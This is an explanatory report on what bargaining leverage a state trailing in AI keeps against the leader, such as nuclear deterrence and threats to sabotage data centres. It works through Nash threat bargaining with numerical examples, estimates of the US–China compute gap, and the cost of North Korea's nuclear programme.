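# What leverage states keep when they fall behind in AI: deterrence, sabotage and the power to do damage

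## States that fall behind in AI, and what they get if no agreement is reached

A party to a negotiation has leverage when it can manage without a deal, or when it can make the other side regret refusing one. States that compete over artificial intelligence (AI) may one day negotiate over who may build the most powerful systems and how to share what those systems produce. In this report, the leader is the state ahead in advanced AI, and a trailing state is one that is behind but still has some power to resist or do damage. At the end of 2026, the leader is the United States. Most writers on the subject have China in mind as the trailing state, since it has nuclear weapons and a large AI industry.

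How much a trailing state can get depends partly on whether the leader needs an agreement. The leader has reason to settle soon if it expects its advantage to fade, but it can wait if it expects to be able to dictate terms in a few years.

### Why a lead might last, and why it might not

The argument that a lead in AI could bring lasting dominance usually starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems help engineers build better AI systems, which help more with the next generation. The gains may extend to chips and the factories that make them. If the loop runs fast enough, it ends in superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks,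 and a state that gets there some months early may have systems that no rival can match. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose one's will on all rivals and keep doing so.

Some expect that advantage to be military. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a June 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that superintelligence would give a decisive military edge, perhaps comparable only to that of nuclear weapons.

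A leader might also get there by growing, without attacking anyone. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, one that starts eight times the size of the other stays eight times the size. But once AI and robots can do human work, a country can turn output into more labour, which makes more output, and growth may speed up as the economy gets bigger. Davidson illustrates this with the curve Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant that every country shares. On this curve the growth rate is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast, and the ratio between the two keeps rising.

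Countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world, trading together, would outgrow it. To avoid this, a leader needs more than half of world output, alone or with allies. Davidson thinks a leader could plausibly reach that share. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable shift would take the United States to about 70%.

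Davidson is fairly convinced by the objection that laggards can copy inventions the leader worked hard to make, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, and if their systems showed German workers how to build new robots in German factories, those robots would be in Germany. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

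A reader on the forum LessWrong, commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, disagreed that the leader would need such an effort. The reader argued that leaks, spying and imitation happen at human speed, and would not become a hundred times faster just because the leader's progress did. This is a good reply if the trailing state has only human spies and engineers. It is weaker if that state has its own AI a few months behind the leader's, since the AI can help with the copying.

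Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the research organisation RAND, has tried to pin down when a lead fades and when it feeds itself. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models two blocs and follows the gaps between them, chiefly in the quality of their AI (T), in how widely they use it (D) and in hardware. With hardware plentiful and the initial head start over, the core of the model comes down to two lines:

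- change in T per year = −aT + βD
- change in D per year = ρT − bD

Here a and b are the rates at which each gap would close by itself, through imitation and catch-up. Each gap also widens the other, with β measuring how much the leader learns from using AI more widely and ρ measuring how much better AI encourages wider use. If a and b are both positive, the gaps close when a × b is larger than β × ρ and widen when it is smaller. In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, a and b are both 0.2, so each gap alone would shrink by nearly a fifth a year. But β and ρ are both 0.9, so β × ρ is 0.81, while a × b is only 0.04. The leader pulls away without any self-improving AI, even when a moderate hardware bottleneck is added. A negative a represents an intelligence explosion, in which the quality gap grows by itself.

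Nobody knows the real values of β and ρ, and no earlier technology offers a guide, so Sytsma drew both at random from between 0 and 1. Thousands of simulated runs produced both convergence and runaway dominance, so either could happen, but the runs give little indication of how likely each is. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that its owners can control it. The most relevant result for leverage is that a follower gets much more for its effort if it acts while the gap is small than if it acts late. Once an intelligence explosion is under way, the follower's countermeasures mostly fail.

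There are other reasons to doubt that AI would bring dominance. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues point out that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production, and espionage could make any advantage short-lived. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. Governments still take the possibility of dominance seriously. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) examines whether AI could split the world's economies as the Industrial Revolution did. It calls the future impact of AI uncertain, and says the administration is laying the groundwork for American AI dominance.

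### The gap at the end of 2026

Chinese AI models are months behind American ones in capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the best proprietary models with the best open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download. On December 3, 2026, the strongest open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched the score that Claude Fable 5.1, an American model, had reached on the same index 93 days earlier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead measured the length of the tasks that models can complete, and put the overall lag of open models at about 4.4 months.

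Both are rough proxies for the gap between the two countries. They leave out closed Chinese models, which could make China look further behind than it is, and any models American companies have built but not released, which could make China look closer than it is.

The gap in computing power is far greater. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a November study for the research group Epoch AI, uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. The estimate is equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is roughly 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to the equivalent of 141,000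 H100s by early 2028, still far short of Colossus 2's current capacity.

China also trails in chip production, which is broader evidence than one pair of buildings. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that the chips Huawei makes have roughly one twenty-fifth of the total computing power of Nvidia's. American export controls are a large part of the reason. China is catching up on one bottleneck, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in this memory to fall from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times over the same period.

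A three-month gap matters more the faster the leader is moving. At today's pace, a trailing state can tolerate it. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. If it did, 93 days would bring as much progress as about two and a half years at the old rate. At the hundredfold speed suggested by the LessWrong reader, they would bring as much as 25 years. The state with more chips is also better placed to start and sustain such an acceleration.

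### What each side gets if talks fail

A party's no-agreement payoff is what it gets if bargaining fails. Suppose a baker rents a shop and the lease is up for renewal. If the baker stays, the business will earn €100,000 a year for the baker and landlord to divide. If they cannot agree, the landlord can let the shop to somebody else for €40,000, and the baker can earn €10,000 running a market stall. Those two sums are their no-agreement payoffs, and the pair is called the disagreement point. Neither will accept less than their own no-agreement payoff. Together they earn €50,000 more by agreeing, and if they split that gain equally, the landlord gets €65,000 and the baker gets €35,000.

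The baker can improve on this in two ways. One is to find a second shop where the business would earn €30,000. The other is to point out that the baker owns the ovens and ventilation and could tear them out on leaving, which would leave the landlord with only €20,000 from the next tenant.

| The baker's position | Landlord, if talks fail | Baker, if talks fail | Landlord, if they agree | Baker, if they agree |
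|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market stall only | €40,000 | €10,000 | €65,000 | €35,000 |
| Second shop available | €40,000 | €30,000 | €55,000 | €45,000 |
| Able to strip the shop | €20,000 | €10,000 | €55,000 | €45,000 |

If they reach a deal, the second shop and the threat to wreck the ovens are worth the same to the baker. If they don't, a baker with a second shop has €30,000, while a baker who carries out the threat has €10,000 and has ruined the landlord. The second shop guarantees the baker at least €30,000, so no lower offer is worth accepting. The threat provides no such guarantee because it depends on the landlord's fear, and a landlord who doesn't believe it will keep offering €35,000.

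Writers on AI and international bargaining often fail to distinguish protective capacity from punitive capacity. Protective capacity improves what a state itself gets if talks fail. Air defences, stocks of food and fuel, a domestic chip industry and AI good enough to guard the country's networks all leave the state better off after a breakdown, whatever the leading state believes. Punitive capacity, known more broadly as spoiler capacity, is a state's ability to reduce what a rival gets if talks fail, often at some loss to itself. In 1953 the mathematician John Nash built a bargaining model in which each side chooses such threats before it negotiates.

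Nuclear weapons can protect a trailing state through the threat of punishment. Firing a missile at the leading state's cities shields nobody in the trailing state, where the harm has probably begun by then. But if the leading state believes that an invasion would bring a nuclear strike, it does not invade, and the trailing state keeps its territory. This protection lasts only as long as the leading state believes the threat and cannot disarm the trailing state.

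A trailing state without either capacity could fare very badly if no agreement is reached. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines the premise that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would have lost power altogether or that China would no longer be a great power. The leader, however, might do well without an agreement. Forethought imagines an America with more than half of world output that suddenly stops trading. Even if every country's output temporarily fell to a third of its previous level, America would keep its share and could still outgrow the rest. A leader in that position needs little from an agreement, unless the trailing state can do it serious harm without one.

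How hard it is for a trailing state to make a threat work depends on what it wants. Deterrence uses threats to prevent an action, such as an invasion, while compellence uses them to force one, such as opening the leader's laboratories to inspectors or handing over a share of its AI wealth. Compellence is usually harder because the leader has to give way visibly, whereas a deterred leader can do nothing and say it never meant to attack. A trailing state that wants only to keep its independence can rely on deterrence, but one that wants a share of what superintelligence produces has to compel the leader, unless the leader is already offering a share.

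Three kinds of leverage might serve these ends. The first is nuclear retaliation. Even a far weaker state can make conquest ruinous if its nuclear forces can survive an attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. The second is attacking AI projects through cyberattacks, covert sabotage or open strikes on data centres, which could delay the leader's progress. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) suggests that the threat alone might keep AI progress slow, which is the aim of the 2025 proposal of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The third is damaging shared resources, such as satellite orbits, undersea cables and critical supplies, which would hurt the leader but also the trailing state, because both need them.

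## How threats change the terms of an agreement

A state that sabotaged a rival's data centres or cut undersea cables would probably hurt itself too, by inviting retaliation or losing services it relies on. In Nash's 1953 model of bargaining, threatening to do so can still win the state better terms, as long as carrying out the threat would hurt the rival more.

### Nash's model

Nash had solved a simpler version of the problem as an undergraduate, in a paper for an elective course in international economics, as the mathematician Harold Kuhn recalled in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994). In that version, which appeared in 1950 as *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash took the disagreement point as given. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953), the two sides choose it themselves, in four steps:

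1. Each side picks a threat, meaning what it will do if they fail to agree, and binds itself to carry it out.
2. Each side learns the other's threat.
3. Each side separately names the payoff it demands.
4. If some agreement meets both demands, each side gets what it asked for. If none does, both carry out their threats.

The disagreement point is the payoffs the two sides would get if both carried out their threats. Each side therefore chooses its threat for its effect on the agreement, and may choose one it would hate to carry out. Whether a government could bind itself to carry out such a threat is a separate question.

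The steps alone do not settle who gets what. Suppose there is 100 to divide. If the leader expects the trailing state to demand 20, it does best to demand 80, and if it expects a demand of 40, it does best to demand 60. Many pairs of demands are stable in this way. In a 1950 version of the paper for RAND, Nash described two ways to single one out. One models the negotiation in more detail, and the other starts from axioms that any reasonable solution should satisfy. Both pick the agreement that makes this product as large as possible:

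(u₁ − a) × (u₂ − b)

Here u₁ and u₂ are what the leader and the trailing state get from the agreement, and a and b are what they get without one. The expression, now called the Nash product, multiplies one side's gain from agreeing by the other's.

Kuhn lists four axioms:

- **Units do not matter.** Measuring one side's payoffs on a different scale, or adding a constant to them, leaves the agreement unchanged. This assumes that the solution never needs to compare one side's satisfaction with the other's.
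- **Nothing goes to waste.** The two sides never settle on a deal if another would make one of them better off and neither worse off. This assumes that talks between rational parties do not collapse when both could gain.
- **Irrelevant alternatives make no difference.** If the two sides would choose a certain deal from a long list, they still choose it when other deals drop off the list. This assumes that a deal nobody picks has no influence on the one they do pick.
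- **Equal positions get equal results.** If nothing distinguishes the two sides' situations, they get the same. This assumes equal bargaining skill, which Nash stated openly in *The Bargaining Problem*, along with full knowledge of each other's preferences.

Only maximising the Nash product satisfies all four conditions. To show this, we can take the deal that maximises it and rescale the payoffs so that each side gets 0 without a deal and 1 with this one. No available deal can now give the two sides a total above 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that deal and the original deal otherwise would have a higher product. If every deal with a total of up to 2 were available, the two sides' positions would be identical, so each would get 1. The real problem has fewer deals, but the missing ones would not have been chosen anyway, so the answer stays the same.

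The third axiom is open to dispute. In a 1975 paper, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky criticised Nash's solution for lacking monotonicity (Kalai and Kalai, 2011, *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*). Under Nash's solution, one side can end up with less even when the range of possible deals improves in its favour.

### When one side can pay the other

The solution is much simpler if the two sides can transfer payoffs, meaning that one can give the other something, such as money, that is worth the same to both. It is then in both sides' interest to choose whatever produces the largest total payoff, S, which they can divide however they like.

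The gain from agreeing is S − a − b. If the leader takes x of this gain, the trailing state gets the rest, and the Nash product is x × (S − a − b − x). The product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so each side takes half the gain on top of its no-agreement payoff. That gives:

- leader's share = (S + a − b) / 2
- trailing state's share = (S − a + b) / 2

The terms depend on the no-agreement payoffs only through the difference a − b, so lowering both by the same amount changes nothing. Since the threats do not affect S, the leader picks the threat that makes a − b as large as possible, and the trailing state picks the one that makes it as small as possible. Whatever one gains the other loses, so the choice of threats is a zero-sum game even though the two sides would both gain from a deal.

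If carrying out a threat would cost the rival h and the side making it c, the threat therefore improves that side's terms by (h − c) / 2. When the baker threatened to strip the shop, h was €20,000 and c was zero, so the threat was worth €10,000. If tearing out the ovens had also cost the baker €12,000, the threat would still have been worth €4,000.

### A leader that can suppress and a trailing state that can spoil

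Suppose an agreement over AI would give the leader and the trailing state a total payoff of 100. Without an agreement, the leader can either coexist with the trailing state or suppress it by cutting off its trade and chips. The trailing state can either stand aside while the leader's AI projects go ahead or spoil them. The numbers below are invented. Each cell gives the leader's payoff, then the trailing state's, then the difference.

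| If there is no agreement | Trailing state stands aside | Trailing state spoils |
|---|---|---|
| Leader coexists | 60, 10 (difference 50) | 20, 2 (difference 18) |
| Leader suppresses | 55, 0 (difference 55) | 25, −10 (difference 35) |

The leader wants the difference between its payoff and the trailing state's to be large, and the trailing state wants it to be small. The leader threatens to suppress because suppressing raises the difference from 50 to 55 if the trailing state stands aside, and from 18 to 35 if the trailing state spoils. The trailing state threatens to spoil because spoiling lowers the difference from 50 to 18 if the leader coexists, and from 55 to 35 if the leader suppresses. These threats make the disagreement point (25, −10), the cell in the table with the lowest combined payoff.

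With a difference of 35, the leader gets (100 + 35) / 2 = 67.5 and the trailing state gets 32.5. If the trailing state had no way to spoil, the difference would be 55 and the split would be 77.5 to 22.5. The power to spoil therefore raises the trailing state's share by 10, although using it would take that state from 0 to −10. This gain is half the difference between the leader's loss from spoiling, 30, and the trailing state's loss, 10. If the trailing state would also lose 30, the threat would not increase its share.

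The leader's threat works the same way. If the trailing state stood aside and the leader suppressed it, the leader would lose 5 and the trailing state would lose 10.

These results depend on both sides committing to their threats in advance. If talks failed and neither side was bound, the trailing state would stand aside whatever the leader did, since 10 is better than 2 and 0 is better than −10. Knowing this, the leader would coexist, which gives payoffs of (60, 10). A bargain starting from those payoffs would split the total 75 to 25. Compared with that split, the trailing state gains 7.5 when both sides can commit to threats and loses 2.5 when only the leader can.

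Threats can even leave a side worse off than if no one could negotiate. If the agreement were worth only 80, the same threats would give the leader 57.5, less than the 60 it would get by coexisting with a trailing state that stood aside. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) gives a starker case. When two players cannot make deals, the first gets 1 and the second gets 5. The first player also has a move that would leave both with nothing, which it would never make in its own interest. Once it can bargain with that threat, each player gets 3.

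### Counting what a threat costs its maker

Some theories of bargaining ignore the harm that carrying out a threat would do to the side making it. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley's method, from the early 1950s, starts from the most that each side can guarantee itself. In the example, the leader can guarantee itself 25 by suppressing, and the trailing state can guarantee itself 0 by standing aside. Splitting the gains equally from there gives the leader 62.5 and the trailing state 37.5, which is 5 more than it gets under Nash's method.

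The leader can't get 25 while the trailing state gets 0. The leader is held to 25 only if the trailing state spoils, and spoiling leaves the trailing state with −10. Shapley's method counts the threat to spoil against the leader but takes the trailing state's own payoff from a different action. If spoiling left the trailing state with −20 instead, Shapley's split would not change, but Nash's would become 72.5 for the leader and 27.5 for the trailing state.

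In 1963 the economist John Harsanyi changed Shapley's method to follow Nash on this point, which extended Nash's bargaining with threats from two parties to any number. Kohlberg and Neyman prefer Harsanyi's version because it counts the damage to the party making the threat. An earlier draft, *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017), calls players with this power "spoilers" and works out what they can get when many others have something to lose. If a regulator can block a project that would benefit many people equally, the power to block is worth a quarter of the project's total value. This figure is an average over all the alliances the regulator could join. An alliance with most of the beneficiaries has no reason to block the project, but one with only a few can threaten the rest.

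The regulator's share falls quickly as blocking does more harm to the regulator itself. If the regulator loses a fraction c of what everyone else loses, its share is multiplied by (1 − c)². When c is one half, a 25% share of the total falls to about 6%.

Spoilers also get more when each can act alone. Two regulators who can each block the project get 42% of its value between them. If the project needs approval from only one of them, so that they can block it only together, they get about 8%. On this reasoning, two trailing states that could each disrupt a leader's projects would have far more leverage than two that could do so only by acting together.

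Kalai and Kalai derive the two-party formula in a different way. They split any game into a cooperative part, in which the players have identical payoffs, and a competitive part, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Adding the values of the two parts gives the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value. In the AI example, the cooperative part gives each side 50, half of 100. The competitive part, half the difference in the table, is worth 17.5 to the leader, which brings the leader's total to 67.5 again.

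This solution follows from five axioms that differ from Nash's. Under one of them, a new option never lowers a player's value, so in this theory acquiring the power to spoil cannot worsen a state's terms. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2013) shows that the main theories of bargaining with threats, including those of Nash, Harsanyi, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten, give the same solution for two players with transferable payoffs and full information. The formula is therefore hard to dismiss as a quirk of the Nash product. This result does not show that real negotiators behave this way, and Kalai and Kalai suggested testing the predictions on people bargaining face to face.

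### When payoffs cannot be transferred

The theories no longer agree if the sides can't pay each other. Kalai and Kalai illustrate this with two hot-dog vendors who can each sell at an airport with 80 customers or a beach with 200. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second earns $1, and they share the customers equally if they go to the same place. Each threatens to go to the beach. If both did, the first would earn $300 and the second $100.

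The two vendors would earn the most, $680 in total, if the first had the beach and the second had the airport. With payments allowed, the first gives the second $160, which leaves them with $440 and $240. Without payments, the best they can do is take turns at the beach. Nash's solution splits the days equally, for averages of $420 and $140. A rule that raises the smaller gain as far as possible gives averages of $360 and $160. Both totals are lower than with payments, and the theories no longer all give the same answer.

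States can transfer money, chips, access to AI systems and shares of future profits, but they can't easily transfer military security or a ruling party's hold on power. Suppose the leader in the AI example can't give the trailing state more than 25. Without the power to spoil, the trailing state would get 22.5, as before. With it, the Nash product would be highest at 32.5, but the trailing state can get only 25, so the power to spoil is now worth 2.5 instead of 10.

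The difference a − b makes sense only if both payoffs are in the same unit. Money can be that unit when each side can pay the other. But if the leader fears losing a trillion dollars and the trailing state's government fears losing power, the two losses have no common unit, so one can't be subtracted from the other. Nash's model still has a solution, because the product does not need a common unit. The value of a threat then depends on which deals are available, and the simple rule about who would suffer more no longer holds.

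Attitudes to risk also affect the terms. Kalai and Kalai assume that a party treats a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 as being as bad as a certain loss of 10, but governments facing the end of their state are unlikely to think that way. In Rasmusen's model in *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020), each side decides how tough to be, and toughness brings a risk that the talks break down. The side that dislikes risk more gets the smaller share. A trailing state might therefore threaten something that would hurt the leader far more than itself and still get less than Kalai and Kalai's formula gives it, because it is more afraid of a breakdown.

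### When the sides do not know each other's position

The AI example assumes the leader knows whether the trailing state can spoil, but a real leader might not. A trailing state that can't spoil has a strong incentive to pretend it can, since being believed would raise the leader's offer from 22.5 to 32.5. If the leader offers 32.5, it may be conceding the extra 10 to a bluff. If it offers 22.5 and the threat is real, the talks may fail, leaving the two sides with 25 and −10.

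The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem is a general result in economics about this problem. When a buyer and a seller each privately know what a good is worth to them, and it is uncertain whether a sale would benefit both, no voluntary arrangement can guarantee that every worthwhile sale goes through unless an outsider subsidises it. Each has a reason to misstate its value to get a better price, so some worthwhile sales are lost.

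*Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games* (Kalai and Kalai, 2010) offers a way around this problem in some cases. In another version of the hot-dog story, only one vendor knows whether the day will be sunny enough to fill the beach. Acting separately, the two vendors earn an average of $98.30 a day between them, but they can earn $182 if the informed vendor shares the forecast. They split the joint earnings equally, so that lying about the weather would cost the liar money, and a separate payment between them reflects their unequal positions. This works only when the players can check each other's abilities or earnings. States keep their best AI systems and their plans for sabotage secret, so a similar arrangement would probably need inspections that both sides trusted.

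Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) gave this kind of uncertainty a larger role. Each adversary interprets the other's behaviour, knows that the other is doing the same, and considers what expectations its own actions will create. Schelling later called the capacity to inflict pain and damage the "power to hurt", and treated it as a form of bargaining power that is effective while held in reserve.

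A state with more of this power can be less likely to get what it demands. *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* models a state that makes demands of a target whose resolve it has to guess. A militarily stronger state makes riskier demands, which are more likely to fail. A state that thinks the target is determined asks for less and is more likely to get it. In the AI example, a trailing state that improved its ability to spoil might demand 45 instead of 32.5 and get nothing.

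Better information would not remove the danger entirely. In *The Power to Hurt* (Slantchev, 2003), two states may fight even though they know everything about each other, fighting only harms them both, and they could settle peacefully from the start. Both could accept many different settlements, some much better for one side than for the other, and a state may keep fighting because it expects that giving way first would leave it with one of the worst. Nash's model rules this out by assuming that the two sides never waste anything. In Slantchev's model, they can carry out their threats for some time and then sign an agreement that leaves both worse off than one they could have reached at the beginning.

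## Why a trailing state would pay for the power to do damage

Nash's model takes the threats available to each side as given. But a trailing state that can do little damage now can pay to be able to do more later, so the model needs an earlier stage in which the state decides how much to spend.

A threat raises the trailing state's share by half the net harm, meaning the harm to the leader minus the harm to the trailing state. The trailing state should therefore keep spending on the power to do damage until half the extra net harm equals the extra cost. It bears the full cost because the money is gone whether or not the talks succeed.

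Suppose that spending x lets the trailing state do 20√x of harm to the leader, and that carrying out the threat would do 4√x of harm to the trailing state itself. Because of the square roots, each extra unit of spending adds less harm than the one before. The trailing state's share rises by half the difference between the two harms, or 8√x.

| Spending | Harm to the leader | Harm to the trailing state | Gain in share | Gain minus spending |
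|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 8 | 16 | 12 |
| 9 | 60 | 12 | 24 | 15 |
| 16 | 80 | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| 25 | 100 | 20 | 40 | 15 |

The best choice is to spend 16. At that level, one more unit of spending adds 4/√16 = 1 to the share, which equals its cost.

The 32 that the trailing state gains is a transfer from the leader. The 16 it spends on the threat is a joint loss, because the two sides reach an agreement and the trailing state never uses what it built. Both would do better if the leader paid the trailing state 24 to build nothing. The trailing state would then be 24 better off instead of 16, and the leader would lose 24 instead of 32. But the leader would need a way to check that the trailing state was building nothing, and the trailing state could ask for more a year later.

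### What the leader would pay for defences

The leader can also spend money on defences, such as dispersing and hardening its data centres. Suppose these defences halve both harms. The trailing state's gain falls to 4√x, its best spending falls to 4, and its share rises by only 8. The leader loses 8 instead of 32, so it would pay up to 24 for these defences.

The defences are worth less to the leader if they come late. If the trailing state has already spent 16, they cut its gain from 32 to 16, which saves the leader 16. Early defences save the leader another 8 by discouraging the trailing state before it builds.

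Defences can benefit the leader and still add to the total waste. If they cost 20, the leader ends up 4 better off, but the two sides together spend 24 on threats and defences instead of 16.

### Damage as a substitute for catching up

Instead of paying for the power to do damage, a trailing state could spend the money on its own AI. Better AI is useful even if talks with the leading state fail, and it may also increase the total available for the two sides to divide.

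Catching up may cost more than a trailing state can afford, especially if it is as far behind in chip production as China is. But it can do damage without matching the leader, because a data centre may cost tens of billions of dollars and weapons that could disable it cost far less. A state that has given up on catching up may therefore still find the power to do damage worth paying for.

### Bargaining rules that reward arming less

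How much a state spends on arms depends on how far arms improve its terms. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, study two parties that both claim a piece of land. Each divides its effort between making guns and producing goods. More guns mean a better chance of winning a fight, and therefore a higher payoff if talks fail. The parties then divide the land peacefully, using a rule they both knew in advance. The study compares three rules:

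- **Split the surplus.** Each party gains the same amount over what it would expect from fighting.
- **Equal sacrifice.** Each party gives up the same amount from its ideal payoff, which is the most it could get while leaving the other just willing to agree.
- **Kalai–Smorodinsky.** Each party gets the same fraction of the distance between its fighting payoff and its ideal payoff.

If the parties are identical, each gets half the land under every rule, so neither gains land from its guns. They make the most guns when they split the surplus and the fewest under equal sacrifice, so equal sacrifice leaves both best off. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule falls in between. In simulations, Nash's solution was closer to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule than to the other two.

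When the parties split the surplus, the one that makes an extra gun gets the whole benefit of a stronger claim, but both share the loss because there is less left to divide. Under equal sacrifice, by contrast, making a gun lowers the maker's own ideal payoff, since it takes effort away from production. The gun helps only indirectly, by lowering the rival's ideal payoff. Anbarci and colleagues suggest that diplomats who condemn threats while their governments go on arming may be doing something useful, because a norm against threats makes arming less worthwhile.

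The rules differ only because the parties can't freely pay each other. The baker and the landlord can, so equal sacrifice gives them the same split as before. The landlord's ideal is €90,000 and the baker's is €60,000, which together is €50,000 more than they have to share. Each gives up €25,000, leaving the landlord with €65,000 and the baker with €35,000. A norm of equal sacrifice would therefore do little to discourage threats in a negotiation over money, though it might discourage them in one over territory or security.

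The result also weakens when the parties are very unequal, as a leader in AI and a trailing state might be. There may then be no rule that is best for both. A trailing state whose main asset is its power to do damage has a reason to reject a norm that makes this power less valuable.

*Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* extends the analysis to parties that can also trade with each other. If the gains from trade are large enough, the parties can keep the peace without arms when they divide the resource by splitting the surplus or by equal sacrifice, but Nash's solution always leads to some arming. If the gains are small, the parties arm under every rule. Export controls on chips may slow a trailing state down, but they also reduce the gains from trade that could make arming unnecessary.

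### Arming to deter and arming to attack

States that arm to get better terms may also end up fighting. In Jackson and Morelli's *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (2007), two countries choose how heavily to arm, see each other's choice and then decide whether to go to war. The winner takes part of the loser's future output. The countries can stay at peace without arming if war is costly enough, but if it is cheap enough they may fight at once to avoid paying for arms year after year.

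Between these extremes, no level of arms is stable if both countries hold it. If both were heavily armed, each would prefer to avoid war and could save money by arming a little less. If both were lightly armed, one could arm more heavily and attack. So countries end up at different levels, which Jackson and Morelli call dove, hawk and deterrent. Hawks attack doves. In the simplest version of the model, a country at the deterrent level is too weak to profit from attacking a dove but strong enough that hawks leave it alone. A trailing state's power to do damage is closest to the deterrent level, since destroying a data centre does not conquer anything.

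Jackson and Morelli then add to their model a chance that a dove can pay a hawk not to attack. War becomes less common, but more countries become hawks and fewer choose deterrence. Being a dove is now less dangerous, so the number of hawks grows until being a dove is no more attractive than before. Until the chance of a settlement passes a certain threshold, total welfare does not improve, because extra spending on arms uses up the benefit of fewer wars. If a settlement turns out to be impossible, war is more likely than if nobody had expected a settlement.

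History from 1816 to 2000 partly fits this pattern. Disputes per country became more frequent and wars became less frequent, although the fall in wars is only weakly significant. But negotiated settlements also became rarer, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation.

The leader may attack before the trailing state finishes arming. Suppose that in the worked example a preventive attack would end the trailing state's programme and leave the leader 20 worse off. If the leader can observe the arming perfectly, it will tolerate a capacity that makes it lose up to 20 in the bargain and attack to prevent a larger one. The trailing state therefore spends only 6.25, which gains it 20, and there is no war. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) similarly shows that when a rival can observe military investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters large and rapid shifts in power.

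War becomes possible when the investment is hidden. A state may hope to finish its weapons in secret and present them as a fait accompli, so its rival may attack without conclusive evidence. In the example, the leader would lose 32 if the trailing state completed the full programme. Attacking is worthwhile once the leader thinks the chance that the programme exists is above 20/32, or 62.5%. If it attacks at that threshold, there is a 37.5% chance that the trailing state has built nothing. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

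Threatening a rival's AI projects gets a trailing state better terms only if the rival knows about the threat. But a state that reveals its access to the rival's network is likely to lose that access, and one that keeps it secret gets no better terms and may still come under suspicion.

### What North Korea bought

*Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) found that even sharp increases in military spending brought only modest gains in deterrence. But that finding concerns military budgets in general, and nuclear weapons are an unusually cheap way to threaten enormous damage. North Korea is a good test because it had no hope of matching the United States economically or in conventional arms.

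The direct cost of North Korea's nuclear programme was low. NDTV's *North Korea overcomes poverty, sanctions with cut-price nukes*, a Reuters report from January 2016, gives a South Korean government estimate of $1.1 billion to $3.2 billion for the entire programme up to then. North Korea's official economy was worth $28.4 billion in 2014, so the programme had cost 4% to 11% of one year's output. The state kept costs down by using nearly free labour and making most parts itself. These figures are very uncertain. The campaign group Global Zero put the cost at $700 million for 2011 alone, and at that rate five years of spending would exceed the top of the South Korean range.

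Missiles are an additional expense for North Korea, which spent an estimated $400 million to $650 million on 33 of them in the first part of 2022, according to a South Korean defence institute cited in Oman Observer's *North Korea's missile tests cost up to $650 million*. The same money could have covered that year's food shortage. None of these estimates include the further cost of sanctions.

For this, North Korea got a force that the United States has to take seriously. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* (2026) cites outside estimates of about 50 assembled warheads and enough material for up to 90. North Korea has also tested missiles that can reach all of the United States. The American system for intercepting a limited missile attack cost about $65 billion, at least 20 times the South Korean estimate of the nuclear programme's cost.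 North Korea's missiles may already be able to overwhelm that system, according to a Bloomberg assessment quoted in Militarnyi's *North Korea's Nuclear Arsenal Is Gradually Outpacing US Missile Defense Capabilities*. The assessment is uncertain because American military intelligence put the number of North Korea's intercontinental missiles at ten or fewer in 2025.

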